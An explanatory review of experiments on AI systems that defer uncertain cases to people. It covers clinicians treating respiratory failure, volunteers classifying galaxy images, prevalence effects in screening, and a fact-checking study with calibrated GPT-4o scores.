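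The wildlife rule defers whenever the AI's score is in the uncertain range, and within that range it can't distinguish images that people find obvious from images that nobody can make out. An accurate message for this rule would be closer to "the AI can't decide", which doesn't indicate how likely the person is to get the image right.

People who are told that they are the better judge may answer with more confidence, perhaps too quickly, while people who are told that the AI failed may look longer or start to doubt what they see. The informed participants were told only that the AI had passed the image on, not why, so they could read it either way. Their self-efficacy was about the same as that of participants who were not told about the delegation. This could mean that they drew no conclusion, or that some felt flattered and others daunted. The researchers did not ask participants how they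 interpreted the delegation, but they suggest that future experiments explain why the AI delegates a case.

In *Task Delegation from AI to Humans*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave people who received tasks from an AI information about the AI's function, information about its advantages, or no information. Information about its function made people more accurate, while information about its advantages led them to complete more tasks. How uncertain people felt mediated both effects.

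## Hospital clinicians told "the model defers to you"

In the photograph experiments, the AI either answered a question or passed it to a person. A hospital case involves several questions, and an AI can answer some and withhold its answers to others. Jabbour and colleagues tested this partial withholding on 259 clinicians from nine US states, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath.

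Researchers usually evaluate such designs by simulation. Wherever the AI would have deferred, they use the answers that clinicians gave without any AI. This assumes that a deferral doesn't change people's behaviour, and the experiment tested that assumption.

### The patients and the AI

The three common causes of acute respiratory failure are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). A patient can have any combination of them, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A clinician therefore makes three yes-or-no treatment decisions per patient.

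The researchers wrote 45 vignettes based on real patients, each with a medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records and rated how likely each condition was, and the researchers used the average of these ratings as the correct answer. For each vignette, the clinicians in the study estimated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, chose treatments and rated how difficult the case was.

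The AI used the X-ray and the patient's data to score each condition from 0 to 100. A score above 50 meant it predicted the condition was present.

### Three workflows and a rule that used the answers

Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores and 134 to see a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". The deferral rule would withhold at least one score for three of these six patients and none for the other three.

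The rule compared each prediction with the correct diagnosis and withheld it if it was wrong. Real deferral mechanisms make mistakes, so the researchers also had the rule withhold some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The main text says the rule withheld every wrong prediction, but an appendix says it withheld most of them. The appendix is probably right, because only 91% of the predictions shown were correct. The main results don't depend on this discrepancy, because they cover only the conditions on which the rule withheld the prediction.

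No hospital could use this rule, because applying it requires knowing the diagnosis in advance. Real systems withhold predictions that look uncertain. Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested this on data from intensive care patients and found that it can substantially degrade performance when there are several conditions to predict. They attribute this to scores that are badly calibrated for some conditions. The clinicians told that the model deferred to them were therefore reacting to an unusually good deferral mechanism.

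Clinicians in the deferral group also had to pass a knowledge check before they saw any of the AI's output. They had to choose what it means when the tool defers from three answers: the tool believes the condition is absent, it believes the condition is present, or it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They could continue only by choosing the third, which ended by saying that they should make their own assessment. Anyone who chose wrongly could presumably try again, so the check ensured that they had read the right definition, but not that they would still apply it several patients later.

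### Fewer unnecessary treatments, more missed ones

The results for treatment decisions, counting only conditions on which the rule withheld or would have withheld the prediction, were as follows:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment omitted) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

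The middle column shows the harm that selective prediction is supposed to prevent. About nine in ten of these predictions were wrong, and clinicians who saw them made significantly more errors of both kinds. Their accuracy fell by 12 percentage points (p < 0.001).

Deferral removed the extra false positives, but false negatives stayed significantly above the level without AI. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids), clinicians omitted about 31 without AI and about 42 when the AI had deferred. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. A simulation based on the no-AI answers would have wrongly predicted 62% accuracy and 31% false negatives for the deferred decisions.

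The percentages are imprecise estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinicians, patients and conditions. The 95% confidence interval is 47% to 75% for accuracy without AI and 36% to 65% for accuracy with all predictions shown. These intervals can overlap heavily even though the difference is highly significant, because much of the uncertainty is about how hard such decisions are in general, which affects both figures alike.

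The results also depend somewhat on the choice of statistical model. The paper's first version, from 2025, used a model that did not allow for differences between the three conditions. It estimated accuracy at 64%, 53% and 58%, and the fall from 64% to 58% after a deferral was not statistically significant.

### What the random assignment can support

The patients without AI always came first, so the baseline differs from the other two columns in order as well as in having no AI. The published significance tests compare each AI group with the baseline, but only the comparison between the two AI groups is randomised.

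The randomised comparison supports the conclusion for false positives. Clinicians gave 55% of the unneeded treatments when they saw all predictions and 41% when the AI deferred.

The two groups had nearly equal false negative rates, 41% and 42%. The evidence that deferral leads clinicians to omit treatments therefore comes entirely from comparing later patients with earlier ones. If clinicians grew hastier during the survey, which took about 20 minutes, or more reluctant to tick treatment boxes, false negatives would have risen in both groups even if the AI had no effect. A group that judged all nine patients without AI would have shown whether this happened, but the study had no such group.

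Order probably doesn't explain the whole 11-point rise. If it did, wrongly telling clinicians that a condition was unlikely would have had no effect on them, even though wrongly telling them that one was likely raised unneeded treatments by about 15 points. It's hard to see why they would believe only one kind of wrong prediction. But order could still explain some unknown part of the rise.

Jabbour and colleagues also report a mistake in how the survey selected cases. They had meant each clinician to see a given patient only once. After collecting the data, they discovered that the survey had drawn the first three patients without excluding those that would appear later, so some clinicians judged a patient without AI and then met the same patient again with AI. If the two draws were independent, the chance of at least one repeat is

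1 − (39/45 × 38/44 × 37/43) ≈ 0.36

or about one clinician in three. Someone who remembers a patient may simply repeat the earlier answer, which would make the AI's effect look smaller than it is. The researchers repeated their analysis without the second encounters, found no effect on the results and kept all the responses. Repeats should make up only about 7% of the later cases, so it's plausible that they made little difference.

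They also excluded 13 people who finished unusually quickly at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training. Participants received a $50 gift card, which may have attracted people who weren't clinicians.

### The diagnoses changed less than the treatments

Before collecting data, the researchers had named diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, and it gives a milder picture. They counted a stated likelihood of 50 or more as a positive diagnosis. The results for the same conditions, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

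| | No AI | All predictions shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| False negatives | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False positives | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |

After a deferral, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was almost the same as without AI. False negatives rose by seven points, but the increase was not statistically significant. The warning about missed treatments is therefore based on an outcome other than the primary one. Jabbour and colleagues justify emphasizing treatments on the grounds that they are what ultimately affect patients.

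For diagnoses, false negatives rose by seven points and false positives fell by seven, as one would expect if clinicians simply thought each deferred condition less likely. For treatments, false negatives rose by 11 points but false positives did not fall, which suggests that clinicians had become worse at separating patients who needed a treatment from those who didn't.

Part of the discrepancy could come from how the study scored treatments. It counted antibiotics as correct only for pneumonia, but doctors also give them for some flare-ups of COPD. A clinician who saw a high COPD score might prescribe antibiotics for a flare-up, and the study would record a false positive for pneumonia.

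An AI can also change what clinicians do more than what they believe. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. However, these residents saw an explicit estimate, while the clinicians in the deferral group saw none for the conditions in question.

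### Silence read as "no disease"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the AI had found no sign of the condition. The false negatives fit this explanation well. When a condition was present but the AI wrongly scored it as unlikely, clinicians who saw all predictions omitted 41% of the needed treatments. Those who instead saw the supposedly neutral message "the model defers to you" omitted 42%.

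The evidence from false positives is less clear. If clinicians read a deferral as "unlikely", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI. They made fewer false positive diagnoses, but they did not give fewer unneeded treatments.

Radiologists knew of a similar danger long before selective prediction. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist may be tempted to treat everything unmarked as healthy. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, warns that radiologists must not disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked. In one study it describes, the software detected 40 of 49 lesions and left the other nine unmarked. A missing CAD mark does at least mean that the software found nothing there, whereas a deferral means only that the system withheld its prediction.

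In this experiment, a clinician who lowered their estimate of how likely a condition was after a deferral moved it in the wrong direction. Always giving the more common answer for the withheld conditions would have been right 53.5% of the time, so these conditions were present about as often as they were absent. In the hospital data that the researchers used to set the AI's cut-offs, 31% of patients had pneumonia, 22% had heart failure and 8% had COPD, an average of about 20%. The vignettes may have contained more disease, but if they were at all similar, a deferral was a reason to think a condition more likely. The clinicians could not have known this, because nobody told them how often deferred conditions were present.

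### Attention drawn to the conditions the AI named

Another explanation is possible even if the clinicians understood the message. The screen showed scores for some conditions and not others, and those with scores may have come to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they are easier to recall. This bias could not have arisen among the wildlife volunteers, who answered a single question about each picture.

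*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence that physicians favour diagnoses that an AI lists. In the study, 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital had two minutes to read each of 16 vignettes and write down up to three possible diagnoses. Half also saw a list of ten diagnoses from an AI. Of the diagnoses these physicians wrote down, 70.2% were on the list, compared with 55.1% among physicians who never saw it. The difference was about as large for the eight vignettes where the list did not include the correct diagnosis.

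The parallel is loose. The physicians in Harada and colleagues' study had three blank lines for diagnoses, so each one they copied from the list took the place of another. In the respiratory study, the response form named all three conditions every time, so nobody could forget to consider pneumonia. But a clinician could still see a high score for heart failure, accept it as the reason the patient is short of breath, and stop looking for a second cause.

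The existing data could test that version of the explanation. If it is right, clinicians should omit more treatments for a deferred condition when the AI rates another condition as likely than when it rates the others as unlikely. If they simply read the deferral as "no disease", the AI's scores for the other conditions should make little difference.

### Difficulty and slower thinking

Jabbour and colleagues had expected clinicians to take a deferral as a sign that the AI had struggled, and to find the case harder. As with the wildlife photographs, the clinicians may have put in extra effort, but here the researchers suggest that this effort might have caused errors. They cite research suggesting that clinicians make more diagnostic errors when they reason slowly and analytically than when they rely on fast intuition.

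Their difficulty ratings rose only slightly, from 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.11–1.23) without AI to 1.27 (1.20–1.35) with deferral. Both averages are close to the bottom of the four-point scale, although clinicians got more than a third of these decisions wrong even without AI. A rise of 0.10 is equivalent to one clinician in ten choosing the next category up. Clinicians rated each patient as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether it was the deferred condition that seemed difficult.

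There's little sign that people in the deferral group slowed down. The median time for the whole survey was 19 minutes in one group and 20 in the other. They could have thought longer about a few deferred conditions without changing the total much, but slower thinking is the weakest of the three explanations.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A further group could receive the same scores, with the same conditions withheld, but no message about deferral. If false negatives rose in that group, attention to the visible conditions would be enough to cause them. If they rose only when the message appeared, the cause would be what clinicians inferred from the message.

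Clinicians who have seen three scores for one patient will notice when the next patient has two. They may take the missing score to mean "nothing found", which is the inference this group is supposed to rule out. Researchers could prevent this by telling the group that the tool assesses only certain conditions in each patient, for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

In the opposite design, the AI would defer on all three conditions. Clinicians would then read the message three times with no score to draw their attention elsewhere, so the attention account predicts no rise in false negatives. Bondi and colleagues varied the deferral status and the prediction separately. One of their experimental conditions showed neither, and the respiratory study has no equivalent.

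It would also help to ask clinicians directly what they think the AI would have predicted. If most answer "unlikely" after passing the knowledge check, they know the definition but don't use it.

### Training and earlier use of AI

The researchers also compared physicians with physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose medical training is shorter, but had too few participants to test for significance within these groups.

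Wrong predictions affected physicians less than clinicians with shorter training, whose diagnostic accuracy fell from 68% without AI to 45% when they saw all predictions and 59% with deferral. Physicians' accuracy was 64%, 58% and 62% in the same three conditions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that people with shorter training may have less confidence in their own judgement because they usually work under a physician's supervision, while physicians learn to question other people's decisions. In both groups, the rate of diagnostic false negatives was higher after a deferral than without AI, by 11 percentage points for the clinicians with shorter training and seven for physicians.

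The other split is by experience with AI. Of the 259 clinicians, 78 said they had used AI in their practice and 181 had not. According to the paper's abstract, the rise in false negatives after a deferral was especially large among those who hadn't used it. This would make sense if people learn from experience that a deferral doesn't mean the patient is healthy.

The diagnoses support this only weakly. Diagnostic false negatives rose by eight points among newcomers (from 39% to 47%) and by five points among experienced users (from 40% to 45%). That three-point difference is far too small to detect with this sample, because each AI group contained only about 40 experienced users, who each saw three patients with predictions that the rule would withhold.

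The experienced users were also older than the newcomers (median age 38 compared with 34), more likely to be men (59% compared with 38%), and less likely to be physician assistants or nurse practitioners (17% compared with 31%). Any of these differences could affect how people respond to a deferral. Even if none did, clinicians who choose to use AI may have understood it better from the start, so the comparison can't show that practice would help the newcomers.

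A preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions suggests that people's view of their own expertise also affects how they respond when an AI abstains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI that advised on every decision and others one that sometimes abstained. They chose the abstentions at random and kept advice quality the same in both groups. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while those who did not tended to accept less. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing an AI's advice with one's own judgement, which abstention seems to reduce for people who trust their judgement.

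They measured how people respond to advice that an AI does give, so their result is relevant to the predictions that clinicians could still see. The hospital data show no such reversal for those predictions. Treatment accuracy on them was about two points higher in the deferral group than in the group that saw every prediction, and it was two or three points higher among physicians, clinicians with shorter training, experienced users and newcomers alike. But none of these splits measures how expert the clinicians thought they were, and accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether they accepted the AI's predictions.

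### When the visible predictions make up for the loss

The predictions that the rule left on the screen helped. For those conditions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw all predictions and 83% for clinicians in the deferral group. Both gains were statistically significant. Whether a system with deferral improves decisions overall depends on how much it withholds. If w is the withheld share of predictions, then compared with having no AI,

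change in accuracy (in points) = (1 − w) × 7 − w × 7

The AI with deferral produces a net gain as long as it withholds less than half of its predictions. If it shows them all, it gains five points on the reliable predictions and loses 12 on the others, so it produces a net gain only if the unreliable ones make up less than about 29% of the total.

The break-even point is lower for missed treatments. When clinicians could see the prediction, false negatives fell from 15% without AI to 11% in the deferral group, though the difference was not significant. When the prediction was withheld, false negatives rose by 11 percentage points. If predictions were withheld for more than about 27% of the treatments patients need, clinicians using this system would miss more needed treatments than clinicians without AI. A hospital's clinicians could therefore make more correct decisions overall and still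 leave more patients untreated. These thresholds assume that the study's estimates are accurate, even though the baseline always came first.

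## Galaxy images and what reviewers expect a queue to contain

Each hospital clinician saw only a few withheld predictions. Someone who reviews a long queue of deferred cases also learns which kinds of case are common in it, and may start to judge each new case partly by the earlier ones. Pesenti and colleagues studied which cases deferral methods put in such a queue, and then how an uneven mix of cases affects reviewers.

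### Why deferral favours the rarer class

The three methods they tested give each case a confidence score and defer cases that score below a threshold. Selective Prediction uses the highest probability the classifier assigns to any answer. Compare Confidence takes the classifier's confidence and subtracts that of a human-error model like the one Hemmer and colleagues used. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together. Engineers set the threshold to reach a chosen coverage, the share of cases the AI decides itself.

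On the chest X-rays, the methods deferred 38–48% of pneumothorax images at 90% coverage. Assuming pneumothorax was as common in the test set as in training, they deferred only about 9% of the other images. At low coverage, they deferred up to 100% of the pneumothorax images.

Bayes' rule would produce much of the gap even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, so the shortage of training examples is only part of the reason. At a prevalence of 3.21%, the odds that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax are about 1 to 30. If the X-ray has a feature that is 30 times as common in pneumothorax images as in others, the odds become even, and the classifier is as uncertain as it can be. If it instead has a feature that is 30 times as common in images without the condition, the chance of pneumothorax falls to about 0.1%, and the classifier is almost certain. Evidence of the same strength therefore puts an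 X-ray in the queue when it favors pneumothorax but not when it counts against it.

To test whether imbalance in the training data causes the effect, Pesenti and colleagues made one class progressively rarer in the training set, retraining the system each time at 90% coverage. One of their datasets came from Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers label telescope images of galaxies. A smooth galaxy fades gradually from its centre, while a non-smooth one has visible structure such as spiral arms or a bar. Among the deferred galaxy images, the rarer class's share rose from 51% to 90% with Realizable Surrogate, from 53% to 91% with Selective Prediction, and only from 46% to 67% with Compare Confidence. On a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, however, its share ended at 90% or more with all three methods.

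Pneumothorax is overrepresented among the deferred X-rays but is probably still a small minority of them, whereas the class that was rare in training makes up nine tenths of the images people see in the galaxy queue.

### 150 galaxies in three different mixes

The user study used galaxies because judging them takes no expertise. The researchers started from images that Realizable Surrogate had deferred. They removed poor pictures, galaxies seen edge-on and any image on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers had agreed, then picked 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth galaxies. These images are cleaner than a real deferred queue would be. But every group saw images from the same two pools, so harder pictures are unlikely to explain differences between groups.

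The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific and kept 226 after excluding those who had left the browser tab more than once. Each participant judged 150 galaxies, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were smooth, depending on the participant's group. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

All participants read the same instructions, which stated that an AI had been working on galaxy images and had "decided it was safer/better to involve a human decision maker" for these 150. The instructions did not mention the mix. Participants then saw six example images of each class and practised on four galaxies, again without feedback.

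The results were as follows. Figures with "about" follow by arithmetic from the averages that Pesenti and colleagues report.

| | 10% smooth | 50% smooth | 90% smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth galaxies judged correctly | 79% | 72% | 62% |
| Non-smooth galaxies judged correctly | about 65% | about 78% | 86% |
| All answers correct | 66% | 75% | 65% |
| Share of "smooth" answers | about 39% | about 47% | about 57% |

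Participants did worse on whichever class was common in their queue and better on the rare one. Compared with the even queue, all of these differences were significant except the rise from 72% to 79%.

The last row comes from adding the correct "smooth" answers to the mistaken ones. For the queue that was 90% smooth, that gives

0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 14% ≈ 57%

People who saw nine smooth galaxies for every non-smooth one answered "smooth" 57% of the time, almost as if they expected an even mix. Ordinary mistakes explain part of the gap between 57% and 90%, because anyone who misjudges some galaxies of each class will give a more even set of answers than the truth. If these participants had judged each galaxy as the group shown an even mix did, they would have answered "smooth" about 67% of the time. The remaining ten points come from a change in how they judged.

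Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can show what kind of change it was. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell the two classes apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before giving a particular answer. With H for the share of smooth galaxies judged smooth, F for the share of non-smooth galaxies judged smooth, and z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

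sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The averages in the table give a sensitivity of roughly 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 as the share of smooth galaxies rises from 10% to 90%, so participants could tell the classes apart about equally well in each queue. The criterion rises from −0.2 to 0.1 to 0.4, which means people wanted more evidence before answering "smooth" when more of the galaxies were smooth. Someone who knew the mix and wanted to be right as often as possible would have wanted less evidence as the share rose.

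### A ten-point drop that was not significant

Overall accuracy fell from 75% in the even queue to about 65% in the uneven ones, but in the main statistical analysis the effect of the mix on accuracy was far from significant (p = 0.735). These results are compatible because they measure different things.

The statistical model includes each galaxy's class and compares the groups as if everyone had seen both classes equally often. With equal weighting, accuracy is about 72%, 75% and 74% for the three groups, which hardly differ. Raw accuracy weights each class by how often participants saw it, and in the uneven queues, nine in ten images belonged to the class they had become worse at. In another model that left out galaxy class, the groups differed significantly (p = 0.007).

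The raw accuracy matters more to whoever runs the system, because it describes the decisions people actually made, but it needs to be adjusted for difficulty. Smooth galaxies were slightly harder than non-smooth ones in the evenly mixed queue, so a reader who judged galaxies the same way in every queue would have scored about 73% in the mostly smooth queue and 77% in the mostly non-smooth one. The uneven mix therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 and 11 points, respectively. If a system defers 10% of its cases, a drop of that size lowers its total accuracy by about one percentage point.

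### Do people break up streaks?

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants showed the test-taker's effect. Students taking a multiple-choice exam expect the correct answers to be scattered, so after four correct "B"s in a row they begin to doubt the fifth, and some switch to a wrong answer. Galaxy participants who expected a mixed queue might likewise have grown uneasy after a run of "smooth" answers.

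To check this, the researchers looked at the trials on which a participant switched from one answer to the other. In both uneven queues, the switch was more often a mistake after a longer run of identical answers. This pattern did not appear in the even queue.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern would appear even if people ignored runs of the same answer. In the mostly smooth queue, nearly all "smooth" answers were right, but only about one in five "non-smooth" answers was. Long runs in that queue are mostly runs of "smooth", so the answer that ends one is usually "non-smooth", and usually wrong. If every answer were independent of the one before, the answer that ended a run would be right about 64% of the time after a run of one, 43% after a run of five and 27% after a run of ten. In the even queue, both answers were right about three quarters of the time, so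 run length would make no difference. A better test would be whether people are less likely to call a given galaxy smooth after a long run of "smooth" answers than after a short one.

The researchers call this analysis exploratory and its results inconclusive. They infer from the answers that reviewers expected an even mix, possibly for several reasons. Six examples of each class may have suggested it. The message about the AI may have too, since a reviewer who learns that a classifier was uncertain between two answers could reasonably guess that each is right half the time. Every group read that message, so the study can't show whether it contributed. Adding a group that judged the same galaxies without hearing of an AI would settle that.

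Participants also had little chance to correct a wrong expectation, and their accuracy stayed level across the three blocks of 50 images. Without feedback, they could estimate the mix only from their own answers, and someone who had answered "smooth" 57% of the time had no obvious reason to suspect that the true figure was 90%.

Another explanation is that people's idea of a non-smooth galaxy widened. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether coloured dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they saw more neutral faces as threatening. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. According to Lyu and colleagues, the effect is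 most reliable when people get no feedback, don't know how common each category is and have no clear standard for the category. These conditions fit the galaxy task well. A participant who has seen dozens of smooth galaxies may come to see a faint irregularity as structure, without thinking about how the answers should be distributed.

### Rare targets that people miss

Psychologists who study visual search usually find the opposite error. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in an artificial version of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a follow-up with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the miss rate rose from 20% to 46% when the share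 of bags with a target fell from 50% to 2%.

The prevalence effect also occurs among professionals trained to find weapons, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) reported in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The screeners examined five sets of bags, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. They were better at spotting threats in the fourth set, and some of that alertness carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

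The most realistic evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists shared the work, and each test case went to one of them. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, as expected, but the change was not significant.

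The two settings differed in prevalence, and the radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder with real patients.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may have inflated the average. These people moved their criterion towards the common answer, the opposite of what Pesenti and colleagues' participants did.

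Part of the difference may lie in the task. Someone searching a suitcase or a mammogram can stop too early, and people stop sooner when they rarely find anything. A galaxy sits in the middle of the picture, so participants don't have to search for it. Inattention may also matter more in search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute missed rare targets mainly to drifting attention. Drifting attention should have lowered accuracy on the rare galaxies, but participants judged those more accurately.

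### Feedback, training and knowledge of the queue

People can learn from feedback how common positives are. Suppose someone misses positives and raises false alarms equally often when half the cases are positive. If positives become rare, most of their errors will be false alarms, because there are more negatives to get wrong. A person who sees each error marked will notice this and say "yes" less often. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the criterion shift by almost one standard deviation. Summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication.

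Lyu and colleagues directly tested the effect of feedback using images of white blood cells. Participants had to spot blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The analysis covered 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals, who each judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set of 360, half of the first 120 images showed blast cells, compared with 20% of the rest. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell once blast cells were rare, though the professionals' shift was smaller. Without feedback, neither group's willingness to report one changed significantly.

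So a lack of feedback can remove the prevalence effect without producing the reversal seen with galaxies. Lyu and colleagues review face-matching experiments without feedback, and the results were just as mixed. Some found a shift towards the rarer answer, and one found no significant change.

Training matters because people carry a criterion from one queue into the next. In the blood-cell experiment, participants who did the feedback block first started the second block reluctant to report blast cells, although half of the images now showed one, and did not adjust over the next 120 images. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found the same kind of carry-over. A reviewer who practises with feedback on one mix of cases may therefore keep applying the wrong criterion to deferred cases with a different mix.

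Professionals may also bring a criterion from their regular work. In the blood-cell experiment, the professionals who began without feedback leaned towards "not a blast cell" from the start, while novices did not lean either way. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the professionals were used to seeing few blast cells. They also note that in many large hospitals an automated analyser screens the samples first, so technologists see a higher proportion of diseased samples than the original population contains, and pathologists see a higher proportion still. Everyone might still expect the original, lower rate.

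Knowing the mix can produce the prevalence effect without feedback. In an earlier blood-cell study, Trueblood and colleagues told participants at the start of each block how common blast cells would be, and participants missed more of these cells when the stated rate was low. The mammographers in Evans and colleagues' study presumably already knew that cancer is rare in screening.

The direction of the error therefore probably depends on what the reviewer believes about the queue. A radiologist who assumes that pneumothorax is as rare among deferred X-rays as in the whole hospital will miss too many cases. The galaxy participants resemble a newcomer who assumes that "the AI couldn't decide" means a 50% chance of pneumothorax, and who therefore reports too many.

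### Telling reviewers that the queue is uneven

Pesenti and colleagues propose telling users that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this. Such a general warning leaves out which class is more common and by how much. For chest X-rays, even a true statement such as "the AI defers pneumothorax disproportionately often" could mislead a radiologist into thinking that most of the queue is positive. "About one deferred image in seven shows a pneumothorax" would be better, if someone has measured the rate and updates it whenever engineers retrain the model or move the threshold.

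An exact figure should improve accuracy on the common class but reduce it on the rare one. If it made participants in the mostly smooth queue judge as the even group did, their accuracy would rise by 10 percentage points on smooth galaxies and fall by 8 points on non-smooth ones. Over 150 images, that is about 13 or 14 more correct answers on smooth galaxies and one more mistake on a non-smooth one. This is a good trade unless a mistake on the rare class is more than about 11 times as bad as one on the common class.

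Participants who made full use of the figure would lean much further towards "smooth". With the even group's sensitivity and a queue that is 90% smooth, the criterion that maximises the number of correct answers gives about 91% accuracy and misses roughly five in six non-smooth galaxies. Answering "smooth" every time would give 90%. Missing that many non-smooth galaxies might not matter, but an airport could hardly accept missing the same share of weapons, so reviewers need to know how serious each kind of error is as well as the proportions in the queue.

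Information about prevalence doesn't always improve detection, either. Lyu and colleagues report that Littlefair and colleagues gave three groups of radiologists different prevalence figures for the same chest X-rays. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but their specificity fell.

One could instead balance the queue by adding cases that the AI would have handled itself. A queue of 90 smooth and 10 non-smooth galaxies would need another 80 non-smooth ones, which would nearly double the reviewing work that deferral was supposed to reduce.

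Short bursts of frequent targets take less work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only the bursts, which came with feedback and were placed among the ordinary trials, increased the detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. Such bursts need cases with known answers, which reviewers' daily decisions can't supply. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, notes that there would be no need for a human screener if anyone knew the right answer.

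Evans and colleagues suggest routinely inserting known cases as part of quality checks. None of their radiologists reported recognising a test case as an insertion while reading. In a deferred queue, errors on such cases would show whether a reviewer expects too many positives or too few, and a manager could check this before deciding what to say about the mix of cases.

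## Fact-checkers who see the AI's score on uncertain claims

Someone who knows the mix of cases in a queue can tell reviewers what share is positive, or go further and show them the AI's score for each case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared these options in a fact-checking experiment and also tested which statements should go to a person. The August 2026 version of the paper has the same measured accuracies as the June 2025 version and adds estimates for a newer AI model.

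### The statements and the score

Participants judged short factual statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia text and tables. Of the 41,969 statements, 65.4% were true, and the instructions included this figure. Participants could look anything up, and the screen had a link to a Google search on the subject. They used a slider to give the probability that the statement was true, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as "true". Participants then saw the correct answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

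The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They calibrated these scores by grouping similar ones and replacing each with the share of true statements in its group. They used comprehension questions to check that participants understood that the scores were calibrated.

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's score. In September, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies in random order. The researchers measured effort by timing each answer, recording clicks on the search link and asking whether participants had used an outside source.

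### From accuracy at each score to the best policy

A designer can choose which statements people receive and what they see with each one, and there are too many combinations to test. Agarwal and colleagues measure one curve and use it to calculate how the designs would perform. The curve, V(x), is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see a score of x. Agarwal and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer who knows it needs no other information about human behaviour. V already includes any bias or loss of effort that the score causes.

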